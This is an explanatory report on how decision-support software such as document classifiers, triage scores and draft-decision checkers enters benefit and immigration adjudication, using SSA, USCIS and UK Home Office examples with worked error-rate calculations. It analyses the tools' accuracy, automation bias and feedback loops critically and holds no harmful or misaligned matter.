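# Decision-support tools and human discretion in deciding benefit applications

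## How officers decide benefit applications and where software enters

In benefit adjudication, an agency decides whether a person meets the legal conditions for a payment, a service or an immigration status, such as disability payments, unemployment insurance, food assistance or asylum. Agencies in the United States decide more cases a year than the whole federal court system (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). The official who decides may be called an adjudicator, examiner, caseworker or, on appeal, judge; "officer" here means any of them.

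Many officers now work with decision-support tools. This software produces output that officers may use, but it does not issue the decision. Agencies describe these tools as advisory because a person formally makes every decision. How accurate that description is depends on what officers did before they had the software and which part of that work it affects.

### One disability claim, from filing to appeal

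The disability programmes of the US Social Security Administration are a useful example because the agency publishes its rules in detail, including the instructions its examiners follow. The statute defines disability as the inability to do "any substantial gainful activity" because of a medical impairment that is expected to last at least twelve months or end in death.

An imaginary claimant, aged 52, has spent most of her working life in a warehouse. An x-ray shows mild wear in one knee. She says the pain stops her from standing for more than ten minutes. She files a claim with the Social Security Administration, where a local field office reviews it and sends it to her state's Disability Determination Services, which makes the first decision under federal rules. There an examiner and a medical consultant work on it as a team, according to the Administration's *Medical/Professional Relations*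 page.

The team asks five questions in a fixed order and stops as soon as one settles the case. The table is based on the Social Security Administration's regulation, *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025), and its accompanying operating instruction, *Sequential Evaluation of Title II and Title XVI Adult Disability Claims* (2024).

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the claimant doing substantial gainful activity? | Not disabled | Go to step 2 |
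| 2 | Does she have a severe, medically determinable impairment that lasts long enough? | Go to step 3 | Not disabled |
| 3 | Does the impairment meet, or medically equal, one on the agency's list? | Disabled | Go to step 4 |
| 4 | Can she still do work she has done before? | Not disabled | Go to step 5 |
| 5 | Can she adjust to any other work? | Not disabled | Disabled |

Step one requires almost no judgement, because the warehouse worker has stopped working and the sequence simply continues. Step two requires some judgement, because a "severe" condition is one that significantly limits the ability to do basic work activities, and there is no numerical threshold for "significantly". At step three, the examiner compares the knee with a list of roughly 200 impairments. A condition that doesn't meet the exact terms of a listing can still "equal" it, and somebody has to judge whether it does.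 Mild wear in one knee is unlikely to meet or equal a listing.

Most of her case therefore depends on the officer's assessment, between steps three and four, of her *residual functional capacity*, the work-related activity she can still manage despite her limitations. The officer uses the same assessment at both remaining steps. Whether the form records that she can stand for six hours a day or for two has a large effect on the outcome, and the officer fills this in before comparing her capacity with the demands of any job. By step five the officer may have little left to decide. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) explains that the agency's guidelines, known as the Grid Rules, direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" based on the claimant's capacity, age, education and work history. Officers exercise most of their discretion (the room that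 law and agency leave them to weigh evidence, ask for more and choose between outcomes) before they reach the final answer.

Her account of the pain is the hardest part to weigh. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 16-3p* (2016) governs how officers do this, and it uses a knee much like hers as an example. The officer first asks whether the impairment could reasonably produce the symptom. Mild degenerative change could produce pain, so her claim passes this step even if the pain she describes seems out of proportion to the x-ray. The officer then judges how intense and persistent the pain is from the whole record, including her daily activities, her medication and its side effects, the treatment she has sought, and what she told her doctors and, earlier, the agency. An officer may not disregard her statements solely because the medical findings do not support them. Inconsistencies between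 her statements do not necessarily make them inaccurate, since symptoms come and go.

Before 2016 the agency called this an assessment of "credibility". It dropped the word to make clear that officers are evaluating symptoms and should not examine a claimant's character. Two conscientious officers can still read the same file and disagree about how long the claimant can stand.

Officers can also disagree about whether a file is complete. Under the Social Security Administration's *How we consider evidence*, an officer who finds the evidence insufficient, or cannot resolve a conflict in it, may take one or more further steps: go back to a doctor, request existing records, order a medical examination at the agency's expense, or question the claimant and others. If the problem remains, the officer decides on the evidence available. This use of discretion is less visible than the final finding,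 but it determines what evidence the finding can rest on. A claim may fail for lack of evidence that an examination would have supplied.

If the state office turns her down, she can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again, she can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who looks at the claim afresh and may call medical or vocational experts. She can submit new evidence at both stages. She can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council, and after that to the federal courts, though Glaze and colleagues note that the vast majority of cases end inside the agency. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* gives average processing times for fiscal year 2025 of 226 days for a first decision, 241 for a reconsideration and 284 for a hearing. These add up to a little over two years, not counting the time she takes to lodge each appeal.

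### From street-level to system-level discretion

The political scientist Michael Lipsky's 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* is the classic account of officials in this position. He argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers have too little time for their cases and work under rules too general to settle each one. They cope by developing routines for sorting people, rationing attention and simplifying the question. In practice, these routines become the policy that people encounter, even when the statute says something different.

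Glaze and colleagues report that when the office supporting Social Security's Appeals Council began to study why decisions came back for correction, it found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges and staff had adopted shortcuts that skipped parts of the prescribed analysis. These shortcuts usually led to an acceptable result, but occasionally they did not.

In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers were moving discretion away from the officers who handle cases. In a *screen-level* bureaucracy, an officer still handles each case, but through a program that fixes which questions to ask and in what order. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, the program handles routine cases itself, and the real discretion lies with the system designers, legal drafters and analysts who turned the statute into code. These people may never meet an applicant or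 see an application. Bovens and Zouridis drew their examples from Dutch student grants and traffic fines, where a few recorded facts can settle most cases.

Software can guide decisions on disability claims more easily than it can make them, because there is no formula for pain. In the mid-2000s, the US Social Security Administration built an electronic questionnaire that led state examiners through the steps of a decision. It built a similar tool for the Appeals Council, based on a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision. Glaze and colleagues reasonably present such tools as a remedy for variation, since staff had previously written up their analyses in whatever form they liked. But whoever writes the questions influences every case decided with the tool, while an officer's idiosyncrasies affect only that officer's cases.

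The same reasoning applies to tools that only advise. Someone has to choose which facts a tool highlights, what level of confidence triggers a flag, and which cases it lists first. These choices are also discretionary, and an officer who keeps full legal authority over the outcome may not know that anyone made them. Social Security used artificial intelligence in one of the most discretionary jobs in government, although some theorists had expected it to matter most in tasks with little discretion.

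### How well officers do without the tools

These tools should be compared with real officers, who fall well short of reading everything and treating similar cases alike.

The outcome of an application depends heavily on who decides it. Judges' grant rates at the hearing stage have ranged from 10% to 90%, according to the *Phase One Report* (2025) of the National Academy of Social Insurance's task force on artificial intelligence and disability benefits. That range could partly reflect differences in the cases judges hear. But GAO (2017), the audit office of the US Congress, held constant the characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices that it could measure, and still estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. *Social Security Disability*, a conference paper on the same analysis, reports that the spread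 narrowed by 5 points between fiscal years 2007 and 2015, which officials credited to better quality checks and training. So the variation can shrink while judges keep their discretion, though in this case it shrank slowly.

These figures cover judges on appeal, so they can't be used to describe precisely the state examiners who make first decisions. However, the National Academy of Social Insurance also reports significant differences in practice and outcome between state offices. Writing about benefit programmes generally, Magesh and colleagues call the pattern "benefits roulette".

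Delay is easier to measure, and the recent record is mixed. The Social Security Administration (2026) announced in June that it had cut the queue of initial disability claims from a high of nearly 1.3 million in 2024 to 853,000. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026) reports from the agency's own data that the queue was back up to 911,000 by 30 September. A first decision now takes 185 days on average, 24 fewer than a year earlier, but 358,000 people are waiting for a hearing, up from about 281,000.

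Error is the hardest of the three to measure. Social Security reports that its state offices' initial decisions were 97.8% accurate in fiscal year 2025, against a target of 97%. That rate is hard to reconcile with judges who differ by 46 points. The discrepancy may arise partly because the figures come from different stages and partly because of what counts as accurate. Glaze and colleagues say that the agency often measures quality by the "bottom line", meaning whether the outcome is acceptable under the rules. Where the rules leave room for judgement, two officers could reach opposite results on the same file and both be counted as accurate. Even if the official rate is correct, about 50,000 of the 2.36 million initial decisions that the agency completed that year were wrong.

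Error rates look higher in some other programmes. Magesh and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 44% of food assistance denials are incorrect and that 20% to 40% of decisions in the Department of Labor's workers' compensation system contain errors. These figures come from separate studies that may define error differently, so they should not be ranked against the Social Security rate. Still, they make it implausible that leaving decisions to unaided officers is a safe default.

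### The four points of entry

Much of the appeal of software comes from the size of the files. The National Academy of Social Insurance reports that one person's medical records can run to more than 1,000 pages, with around 80% of them unstructured, and cites a study that found half of the evidence was repeated from earlier visits. State offices completed 276 cases per staff workyear in 2025, which leaves less than a working day for each. A tool that reads documents can do little for claimants who have hardly any records.

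Software enters this work at four points, the first of which is labelling evidence. Some state examiners use Social Security's IMAGEN program, which applies language processing to medical records and highlights passages it identifies as important. The examiner sees an organised file with certain pages marked. A related program, Insight, flags possible weaknesses in draft hearing decisions. If the software labelled the warehouse worker's x-ray report but not a physiotherapist's note about her ability to stand, it would change where the examiner looks first, though both documents would still be in the file.

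Tools can also sort applications by urgency, expected outcome or suspected risk before anyone opens them, which is called triage. Social Security has long used predictive models in its Quick Disability Determination and Compassionate Allowance programmes to pick out claims for accelerated review. The officer receives a queue, perhaps with a label giving the reason for a case's position. The claimant with the worn knee would probably wait in the ordinary line, and her place in it would depend partly on how many people the model had moved ahead of her.

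The third point of entry is matching, in which software compares a text or case with others and shows the officer the similarities. Social Security uses claims data to group similar appeals so that staff can specialise in them. In asylum work, the same general technique can compare an applicant's written account with other people's and mark the passages they share. A match prompts a comparison that the officer would probably never have made alone, but it does not establish what the similarity means.

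The newest tools summarise the record, propose questions or draft passages of the decision for the officer. Social Security plans to add generative summaries to IMAGEN in fiscal years 2026 and 2027 and to develop systems that help draft decisions. In unemployment insurance, officers often have to establish why someone left a job. Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department to build a tool that suggests topics to pursue and then drafts questions for the claimant or employer, which the officer can edit or delete. Such a tool comes in when officers are choosing what further evidence to seek, well before anyone decides eligibility.

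### Flags, misses and base rates

A flag is a mark that a tool places on a file, page or passage to draw attention to it. A *false positive* is a flag where there is nothing to find, and a *false negative* is a real problem or entitlement that the tool misses. How often each occurs depends on the tool and on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that have the property the tool looks for.

If 20 of 1,000 disability files contain a medical report that would prove the claimant disabled at step three, the base rate is 2%. Suppose a tool correctly flags 18 of those 20 files and wrongly flags one in ten of the other 980, which makes 98 false positives. The officer then has 116 flagged files, and only 18 of them, fewer than one in six, contain such a report. If 200 of the 1,000 files contained one, the same tool, with the same error rates, would raise 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, so roughly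 seven flags in ten would be right.

With enough time, the officer can open the 98 wrongly flagged files and find nothing wrong with them. This also requires resisting automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output despite available signs that it is wrong. The 2 missed files are harder to catch because they are among 884 unflagged files, and nothing on the screen gives the officer a reason to look at them more closely.

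## Tools that label evidence and check draft decisions

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for green cards, work permits and other immigration benefits. An immigration file can run to hundreds of pages, but the officer may need only a few, such as a passport, a birth certificate or a marriage certificate. Some USCIS scanning operations turn each file into one long document with no divisions and no searchable text. The CIS Ombudsman, an office in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that recommends improvements to USCIS, reports in its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) that officers much prefer paper files to these scans. Other scanning operations separate the documents and tag each one by type. The ombudsman estimates that tags and text search can save tens of minutes to over an hour on a single application.

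### How a page gets its label

Tagging software receives a scanned page as an image, so it first converts the shapes on the page into text, a process called optical character recognition. A classifier, which developers have trained on pages that people labelled by hand, then estimates the probability that the page belongs to each type on a list. If the probability of the most likely type passes a confidence threshold set by the developers, the page gets that label and the officer's viewer shows it under that heading. Otherwise the page stays unlabelled among the rest.

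DHS's public description of the USCIS tool doesn't go into this much detail, but a system built for a law firm shows how the middle steps can work. Mukherjee, Oates and colleagues (2020), in *Immigration Document Classification and Automated Response Generation*, wanted to sort the documents that support work-visa petitions. Many arrived as poor scans or faxes, which made text recognition unreliable, so they trained one model on the words of a page and another on its appearance. Their system averages the two models' probabilities and gives more weight to the more confident model:

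P = (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂) / (w₁ + w₂), where w = 1/H and H = −Σ p log₂ p

H is the entropy of a model's probabilities. It is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one type, and it grows as the model spreads its probability more evenly.

Suppose the page is a faint birth certificate. The image model gives a 90% probability to "birth certificate" and 10% to "marriage certificate". The text model, working from garbled words, gives 40% and 60%. The entropies are about 0.47 and 0.97, so the image model gets roughly twice the weight, and the combined probability of "birth certificate" is 74%. The page therefore gets the right label if the threshold is 70%, but no label if the threshold is 80%.

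This calculation doesn't check whether the confident model is right. If both models had reversed their probabilities, the system would have labeled the page a marriage certificate with 74% confidence, and would have filed it as one at the lower threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer wrong labels but leaves more pages unlabeled.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested their system on 104 documents, and it labelled 102 correctly. The test included only two types of document, receipt notices and approval notices issued on the same government form. They chose these because they look alike and are therefore hard to tell apart, but the test gives little indication of how accurate a system would be when choosing among dozens of types.

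### What DHS has published about the Evidence Classifier

USCIS introduced its Evidence Classifier in 2020, DHS's chief technology officer said in GovCIO Media's *AI, Data Sharing Streamline Mission Delivery at DHS*. The tool is part of ELIS, the agency's electronic case system. It tags individual pages with some of the most common and important types of evidence, according to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, which federal rules require the department to publish. FedScoop's *Homeland Security updates AI inventory with multiple immigration-related use cases* reported that USCIS added the tool to the inventory some years after introducing it. However, DHS appears to have disclosed the tool elsewhere before then.

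According to the inventory entry, the classifier saved around 24 million page scrolls between 28 September 2021 and 20 May 2022. DHS converts this into 13,348 hours by assuming that an officer takes two seconds to review a page. The share of cases decided within 30 days also rose as a result, according to the entry, from about 30% to 58%.

The second claim is hard to accept on this evidence. Over those eight months, 13,348 hours is about the working time of ten full-time officers, while USCIS received 230,162 applications for work permits alone in October 2022. Saving that many hours could transform processing times only for a small group of cases, and it's unclear from the entry which cases the percentages cover. The entry gives a before-and-after comparison but no similar group of cases handled without the tool, so staffing, filing volumes or other changes could explain much of the improvement.

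The number of scrolls saved also doesn't measure accuracy, because an officer who goes straight to the wrong page of a 300-page file and reads no others saves as many scrolls as one who goes straight to the right page.

More recent disclosures seem to add little. DHS released its 2025 inventory in late January 2026, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Alma, a company that manages immigration petitions for employers, reviewed a recent inventory in its undated *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The review still lists the classifier, with the same figures from 2021–22. Neither it nor the older entry gives an accuracy rate. In April 2026, the law firm Cozen O'Connor wrote in *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* that USCIS had not published any error-rate data.

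### A misplaced page in a 300-page file

Without published error rates, an example with invented numbers can show how labelling errors would affect decisions. A green card applicant submits 300 pages, including five documents that the officer must see. The classifier finds and correctly labels each of these documents 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so it misses or mislabels at least one essential document in roughly one file in ten.

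In this applicant's file, the tool has labelled her birth certificate, on page 214, as a school record. When the officer looks under "birth certificate", he finds nothing, although the page is still in the file and he has full authority to read it. He can go through the whole file, which takes ten minutes at DHS's assumed two seconds a page, or he can send a *request for evidence*, a letter asking the applicant for the missing document. Many officers would reasonably send the letter, and some weeks later the applicant would post a second copy of a document that USCIS already had.

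The officer can't assume that the tool has missed a document, because some applicants do forget to send one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants have left one out. The tool will also make about 86 of the 900 complete files look incomplete, so officers will see 186 files with an apparent gap, and in nearly half of them the document is there. At ten minutes each, searching all 186 by hand would take 31 hours, or about 22 minutes for each applicant spared a mistaken request. That seems worthwhile for the public, but an officer with a daily target sees only a ten-minute search that will probably find nothing.

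A wrong flag is much easier to deal with. For example, DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the USCIS Electronic Immigration System* (2024) describes another tool in ELIS, which checks the photographs that people upload with online applications for work permits. Applicants see a green tick if the photo meets the requirements and a message if it fails. Religious headwear or facial paralysis can cause a failure even though the rules allow the photo. The applicant can override the result and submit the photo anyway, and a member of staff then reviews it. The tool still puts an extra burden on these applicants, but everyone involved can see the failed result and decide that it is wrong.

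People also complain about errors they can see. USCIS once gave its fingerprint technicians a score that warned them of poor-quality prints. The technicians objected because it required more repeat fingerprinting than expected, and the inventory now lists the tool as no longer in use. An officer who doesn't know that the software missed evidence on page 214 can't complain about it. The applicant learns that something went wrong when USCIS asks her for evidence she has already sent, but the agency will learn that its software caused the problem only if somebody compares her reply with the original file.

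### Passages in medical records

Disability examiners have the same difficulty with long medical records. Social Security's IMAGEN program helps them search these records by highlighting passages. Labeling whole pages would often be too crude, because one clinic note may contain a blood-pressure reading, a list of medicines and a single sentence about how long the patient can stand.

A missed passage can be harder to notice than a missing birth certificate. The immigration officer knows that there should be a birth certificate, so an empty heading prompts the officer to ask about it. No rule requires a disability file to contain a physiotherapist's remark that the claimant can stand for only ten minutes. If the program fails to highlight that remark, an examiner who relies on the highlighted passages may conclude that there is no such evidence and assess the claimant's residual functional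 capacity without one of the most useful sentences in the file. The examiner might order a medical examination that provides the missing information. Otherwise, the examiner will probably deny the claim, and the claimant may never learn why the physiotherapist's remark made no difference.

### Checking a draft decision

Social Security staff use the Insight software later, once there is a written decision to check. At the hearing stage, a decision writer turns a judge's instructions into a draft, and hearing staff can run Insight on it before the judge issues the decision. Appeals Council staff run Insight on decisions that hearing offices have already issued, before recommending what the appellate judges should do.

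Glaze and colleagues explain that Insight first extracts the findings and reasoning from the text. It then retrieves information about the claimant and case from the agency's other systems. Finally, it applies fixed rules and machine-learning models to all of this information and raises alerts on about 30 possible quality issues. Extraction relies heavily on the agency's templates, which make every decision set out the same findings in the same order. A program can find the conclusion at step four much more reliably when that conclusion always follows the one at step three.

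One check compares the age rule cited in a decision with the claimant's date of birth. If a draft for the 52-year-old warehouse worker relied on a rule for people under 50, Insight could alert the writer, who would look at the date and correct the draft. Staff can easily check and reject this kind of alert because it points to a particular statement, which they can compare with a known fact. Insight doesn't propose a remedy, and its interface reminds staff to treat each alert as a starting point for their own analysis.

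But Insight works from the decision and structured case data, so it can catch a decision that contradicts itself or the case data far more easily than one that leaves out a piece of medical evidence. A draft may say that the worker can stand for six hours a day and apply every later rule correctly, yet still be wrong because nobody noticed the physiotherapist's note.

A group of staff at Social Security's Appeals Council began using Insight voluntarily in early 2017. All adjudicative staff at that level had it by late 2017, and hearing staff got it in late 2018. During the trial, the agency found that the tool did not slow case processing, which had been a concern, and a large majority of staff who answered a survey found its feedback accurate and easy to interpret. Later internal studies associated its use with more efficient processing, more correction of problems during drafting and better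 recognition of problems on appeal.

These results are encouraging and better than anything DHS has published about the Evidence Classifier, but they don't establish that claimants get more correct decisions. People who volunteer to try new software may differ from their colleagues, and catching more quality issues doesn't necessarily mean reaching the right outcome more often. Glaze and colleagues, citing the Social Security Inspector General's 2019 review and other research, conclude that formal evaluation of Insight's effect on accuracy and on *remands* (cases sent back for a new decision) has been limited.

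Remand rates would be an imperfect test of Insight. Glaze and colleagues point out that they partly reflect differences between reviewers. The staff who write decisions and the staff who review them also use the same software, so if both groups concentrate on the same 30 issues, remands could fall either because writers make fewer mistakes or because both groups overlook the same things. A better evaluation would give the tool to randomly chosen staff and have experienced reviewers judge decisions against the full medical record without knowing which ones had its help.

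### Is AI driving up requests for evidence?

Immigration lawyers at Cozen O'Connor make a much stronger claim about the tools at USCIS, saying that AI is contributing to a measurable rise in requests for evidence and denials. The firm goes further in the title of its alert, where it calls AI the driver. EB-5 Insights' *The US Government's Expanding Use of AI in Immigration Adjudications* (December 2025) lists the Evidence Classifier among the systems changing how agencies review petitions. A speaker in Mayer Brown's *How AI Is Reshaping US Immigration Strategy and Compliance* (2025) inferred from variations between cases that officers might be using AI-assisted workflows.

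The best evidence for the claim comes from lawyers, who report being asked for documents they had already submitted. A labelling error would lead to such requests, as with the birth certificate on page 214. But an officer in a hurry can also overlook a document in a long, unlabelled scan. To show that the classifier caused the requests, we would need to know how often officers made the same mistake without it.

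Cozen O'Connor also attributes vague, repetitive requests for evidence to AI. This is weaker evidence of AI use because the requests were repetitive before the current tools existed. In 2020, Mukherjee and colleagues observed that requests of the same type often used similar language, and built a program that identified what USCIS was asking for by comparing a request's sentences with those in earlier requests. Alma calls reports of AI-drafted requests "anecdotal and unverified".

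The increase in requests itself seems real. Khanna's *The Algorithm Is Now in the Room* (2026), an article by an immigration lawyer, cites one firm whose clients' rate of requests on H-1B petitions, which are for skilled temporary workers, was 23 percentage points higher in early 2025 than in 2024. That firm's cases may not be typical. The article also reports that the approval rate for national interest waivers, a route to a green card for professionals, fell by 13 points to 54%.

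The timing makes the classifier an unlikely main cause. Khanna reports that requests were 20 to 40 percentage points more common under the first Trump administration than under the Biden administration, and that they rose sharply again from January 2025. USCIS introduced the classifier in 2020, when requests were already common, and used it during the Biden years, when they were less common. Khanna calls the technological cause only "probable" and also describes a clear policy cause, the current administration's instruction to officers to apply stricter scrutiny.

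Other software may still have contributed. Khanna describes requests that wrongly disputed information on a financial support form and that USCIS issued on the same day as the receipt notice. If those accounts are accurate, an automated check at intake is a plausible explanation, though USCIS has not confirmed one. Such a check would be a different kind of tool from one that sorts pages by type. Neither Cozen O'Connor nor Khanna shows how many of the petitions they discuss went through ELIS, where the classifier operates.

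None of this evidence separates the effect of the tools from that of the change in policy, and Khanna says that no public data compare outcomes with and without AI assistance. The claim that AI is driving the increase is therefore unproven, and stricter policy explains the timing better. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because officers now have wider authority to deny an incomplete application without first requesting evidence. A mislabelled birth certificate could now lead to a denial, whereas before the applicant would probably have received a letter and a chance to send it again.

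USCIS could learn much more from its own records. DHS says that the agency keeps work-permit applications in ELIS and one other case system. Analysts could compare how often officers using each system ask for documents that applicants have already sent, as long as they account for differences in who files through each. More simply, they could take a random sample of requests for evidence and search each original file for the document the officer said was missing.

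## Tools that rank and route applications

Triage software gives each application a score or category before an officer opens the file. Agencies use the result in three ways, each with a different effect on decisions.

Suppose a model predicts that a nurse's application for a visitor visa will probably fail. The agency could move her case down the queue without telling the officer about the prediction. It could have the officer scrutinize her application more closely, allowing half an hour for it and five minutes for most others. Or it could tell the officer the expected outcome, perhaps with a red label on the screen. Delay alone barely changes the evidence, whereas extra scrutiny affects what the officer finds and a label affects the officer's expectations.

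One system can do all three, so it isn't enough to know that an agency uses a score "only for triage".

### Moving likely awards forward

The order in which cases are decided matters a lot when queues are long. Glaze and colleagues report that most people appealing to the US Social Security Administration between 2008 and 2019 waited over a year, and that nearly 110,000 applicants died in that period before receiving a final decision on their disability claims.

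The office that supports the agency's Appeals Council helped develop a model to estimate the probability that a pending case would end in an award. The model used only metadata, the structured information in the agency's case-management systems. It was a *naive Bayes* model, which starts with the base rate of awards and adjusts it for each characteristic of the case:

odds of an award = base odds × r₁ × r₂ × …

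Each r is a characteristic's frequency among awarded cases divided by its frequency among the rest. If 3% of cases end in an award, the base odds are 3 to 97. If a case has two characteristics that are each four times as common among awarded cases, the odds rise to 48 to 97, a probability of about 33%. The method is called "naive" because it treats the characteristics as independent. If these two always occur together, the second adds no information, and the correct probability is only 11%.

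This kind of double counting may help explain why, according to Social Security officials, the model overestimated the number of likely allowances. It marked about 10% of cases, while the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5% to 3%. That average is well below even the strictest hearing judges' grant rates, so it may describe a narrower group of cases or the Appeals Council's own decisions.

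If the figures are right, the model would mark 100 of every 1,000 cases, but only 25 to 30 of the 1,000 would end in a fully favourable decision. Even if the model marked all of those, at least 70 of its 100 marks would be wrong. The number of wrong marks is probably higher, because the model is unlikely to have marked every favourable case.

A score this inaccurate can still be useful for ordering a queue. If the model identified most of the likely awards, those claimants would be in the first tenth of the queue, and the other people who moved up with them would get an earlier decision. But a judge who saw "likely award" on all 100 files would see a wrong prediction on at least 70 of them. The agency withheld the predictions from adjudicators to avoid prejudicing the outcomes. This precaution is less effective if judges learn how the agency orders the queue, because they can then partly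 infer a case's score from its position.

Moving some people forward also makes others wait longer. Suppose a claimant has 1,000 cases ahead of her at an office that receives and decides 20 a week. She would normally wait 50 weeks. If two of each week's new cases go ahead of her, the office has only 18 decisions a week left for the cases already in front of her, and her wait grows to nearly 56 weeks. The delay may be justified if it means paying people sooner when they are clearly entitled, but she may be entitled too, because of medical evidence that the metadata doesn't capture.

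The office later extended the project to look for claims that the agency had dismissed for procedural reasons but would otherwise have approved. This seems a particularly good use of uncertain predictions because dismissed claims normally stay closed. A false positive wastes some staff time, but a correct prediction could get a claimant a benefit they would not have received.

### Quick Disability Determinations

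Social Security still uses a different model, in its Quick Disability Determination programme, to screen new disability claims for impairments that usually lead to an award. Under the agency's regulations, a claim qualifies if there is a high probability that the person is disabled and the agency expects to verify the allegations easily and quickly. The agency then refers qualifying claims to a designated examiner in the state office.

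This referral changes the order of cases and, because the examiner knows why the claim has arrived, how much work and what outcome the examiner expects. Such a strong recommendation may make an examiner too ready to approve the claim. But the examiner can use the quick process only to make a fully favourable decision. If the evidence doesn't support one, the claim returns to the ordinary procedure, where the claimant has the same chance to prove her case as anyone else.

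The model therefore cannot directly cause a refusal. Its false negatives are people who qualify for fast processing but don't get it, such as a man with advanced cancer who describes his illness vaguely on the form. He will probably still get his benefit, but he may wait months for it while he is dying.

### How one decision affects the next

Reordering a queue could affect decisions even if officers never see a score, because their judgement of one case may depend on the case before it. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied about 150,000 asylum decisions by US immigration judges. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges generally took them in order of arrival, so the strength of one case should not have predicted the strength of the next. Yet judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant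 asylum if they had granted it in the previous case.

The effect was stronger after several decisions in the same direction and weaker among more experienced judges. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that after several heads in a row a coin is due to land tails. A judge who has just granted several claims may expect the next one to be weak. The researchers could not completely rule out the alternative explanation that an ordinary case looks worse straight after an excellent one.

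The finding gives some reason for concern because a queue with the likely awards at the front will contain more runs of awards. The effect would probably be small with a model like Social Security's. Suppose 30% of the marked cases end in awards, compared with 3% in the ordinary queue. If the effect on disability judges were as large as the highest estimate for asylum judges, previous awards would lower the average chance of success by about 1 percentage point among marked cases and 0.1 points in the ordinary queue. The reordering would result in fewer than one lost award per 100 marked cases. A much more accurate model would produce longer runs and perhaps a larger effect.

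Even this estimate may not apply to ranked disability claims. The asylum judges had no reason to expect several strong cases in a row, but a judge who knows that likely awards come first does. Examiners who decide disability claims from paper files may also react differently from judges who have just heard an asylum seeker testify. The study still gives agencies a reason to check whether similar cases get different results depending on what came before them. Agencies that batch similar cases have more reason to check, because the effect was also stronger when consecutive cases resembled each other. The study doesn't support keeping cases in order of arrival, because the judges made these errors while deciding cases in roughly that order.

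### The UK's red, amber and green visa applications

In 2015 the UK Home Office introduced a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications Green (low risk), Amber (medium) or Red (high), using data that included the applicant's nationality. The Home Office used the rating to decide how much scrutiny each application received, and also showed it to officers. As the UK's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, Bolt (2017) examined the tool's use in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*.

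The rating affected who decided a case. For a time, the Istanbul office also had a "Super Green" category for applications that needed little or no judgement and could go to more junior staff. Managers had to check decisions that departed from the rating, such as refusing a Green application or granting a Red one. They did not have to check Green applications that officers granted, which were the majority of all applications.

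Officers did not follow the colours mechanically. At the Croydon office in the first two months of 2017, they granted nearly half of the Red visit applications and over 80% of the Amber ones, and refused fewer than 4% of the Green ones. The Red figure is good evidence that officers were willing to disagree with an adverse rating. The Green figure is harder to interpret, because it would be equally low if the tool were accurate or if officers were approving Green applications with little scrutiny.

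Officers had little time for each application. The daily benchmark for visit visas was 70 to 75 decisions, or roughly six minutes each. In November 2016 the average in Istanbul peaked at 137 decisions per officer a day, just over three minutes each. Bolt warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", particularly for Green applications, and that officers might look for evidence that fitted the colour and give too little weight to evidence that didn't. The quality checks could not reveal much of this, because managers spent their time on decisions where officers had shown some independence from the tool. Croydon had over 3,600 of those decisions in the two months and only five managers.

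The Home Office rejected the criticism, replying that officers had to assess every application, whatever its colour, before deciding it. Officers did have this legal duty, but the reply didn't address how thoroughly they could carry it out in six minutes. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration later urged the department, in *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, to "demystify" the tool in response to continuing concerns about its influence.

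In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the digital rights group Foxglove took legal action. The charity argued that using nationality was racial discrimination, according to *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by its barristers' chambers, Monckton Chambers. The charity also argued that the tool encouraged confirmation bias and created a feedback loop, in which refusals of a nationality became a reason to keep treating it as suspect.

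The Home Office told the two groups on 3 August that it would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, as Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* reported. The withdrawal took effect on 7 August, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). The case ended without a ruling on the charity's arguments.

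### How differences in scrutiny become differences in risk

An example with invented numbers shows how such a feedback loop can arise. An agency receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in each group are ineligible. The risk is the same in both groups, but officers review Group A intensively and Group B lightly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
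| Ineligible applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Type of review | Intensive | Light |
| Share of ineligible applicants found | 80% | 30% |
| Ineligible applicants on record | 40 | 15 |
| Ineligible applicants missed | 10 | 35 |

A model trained on these records will estimate a risk of 4% for Group A and 1.5% for Group B, because it treats the difference in scrutiny as a difference in risk. If the agency uses the model to decide who gets intensive review, the model will select Group A again, and the next year's figures will be the same. After ten years the records will contain 400 ineligible applicants from Group A and 150 from Group B, and the agency will have ten times as much data with the same bias.

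Officers can't correct this by deciding each case well. All 40 refusals in Group A may be right, in which case an officer or manager who rechecks them will find no error. The error is in the 35 Group B approvals that nobody examined closely, and in the conclusion the agency drew from comparing the totals.

Wrongful refusals would widen the gap. If intensive review also led officers to refuse 2% of the 950 eligible applicants in Group A, the group would have 59 refusals instead of 40. A model trained on refusals would rate the group as even riskier because of those 19 mistakes.

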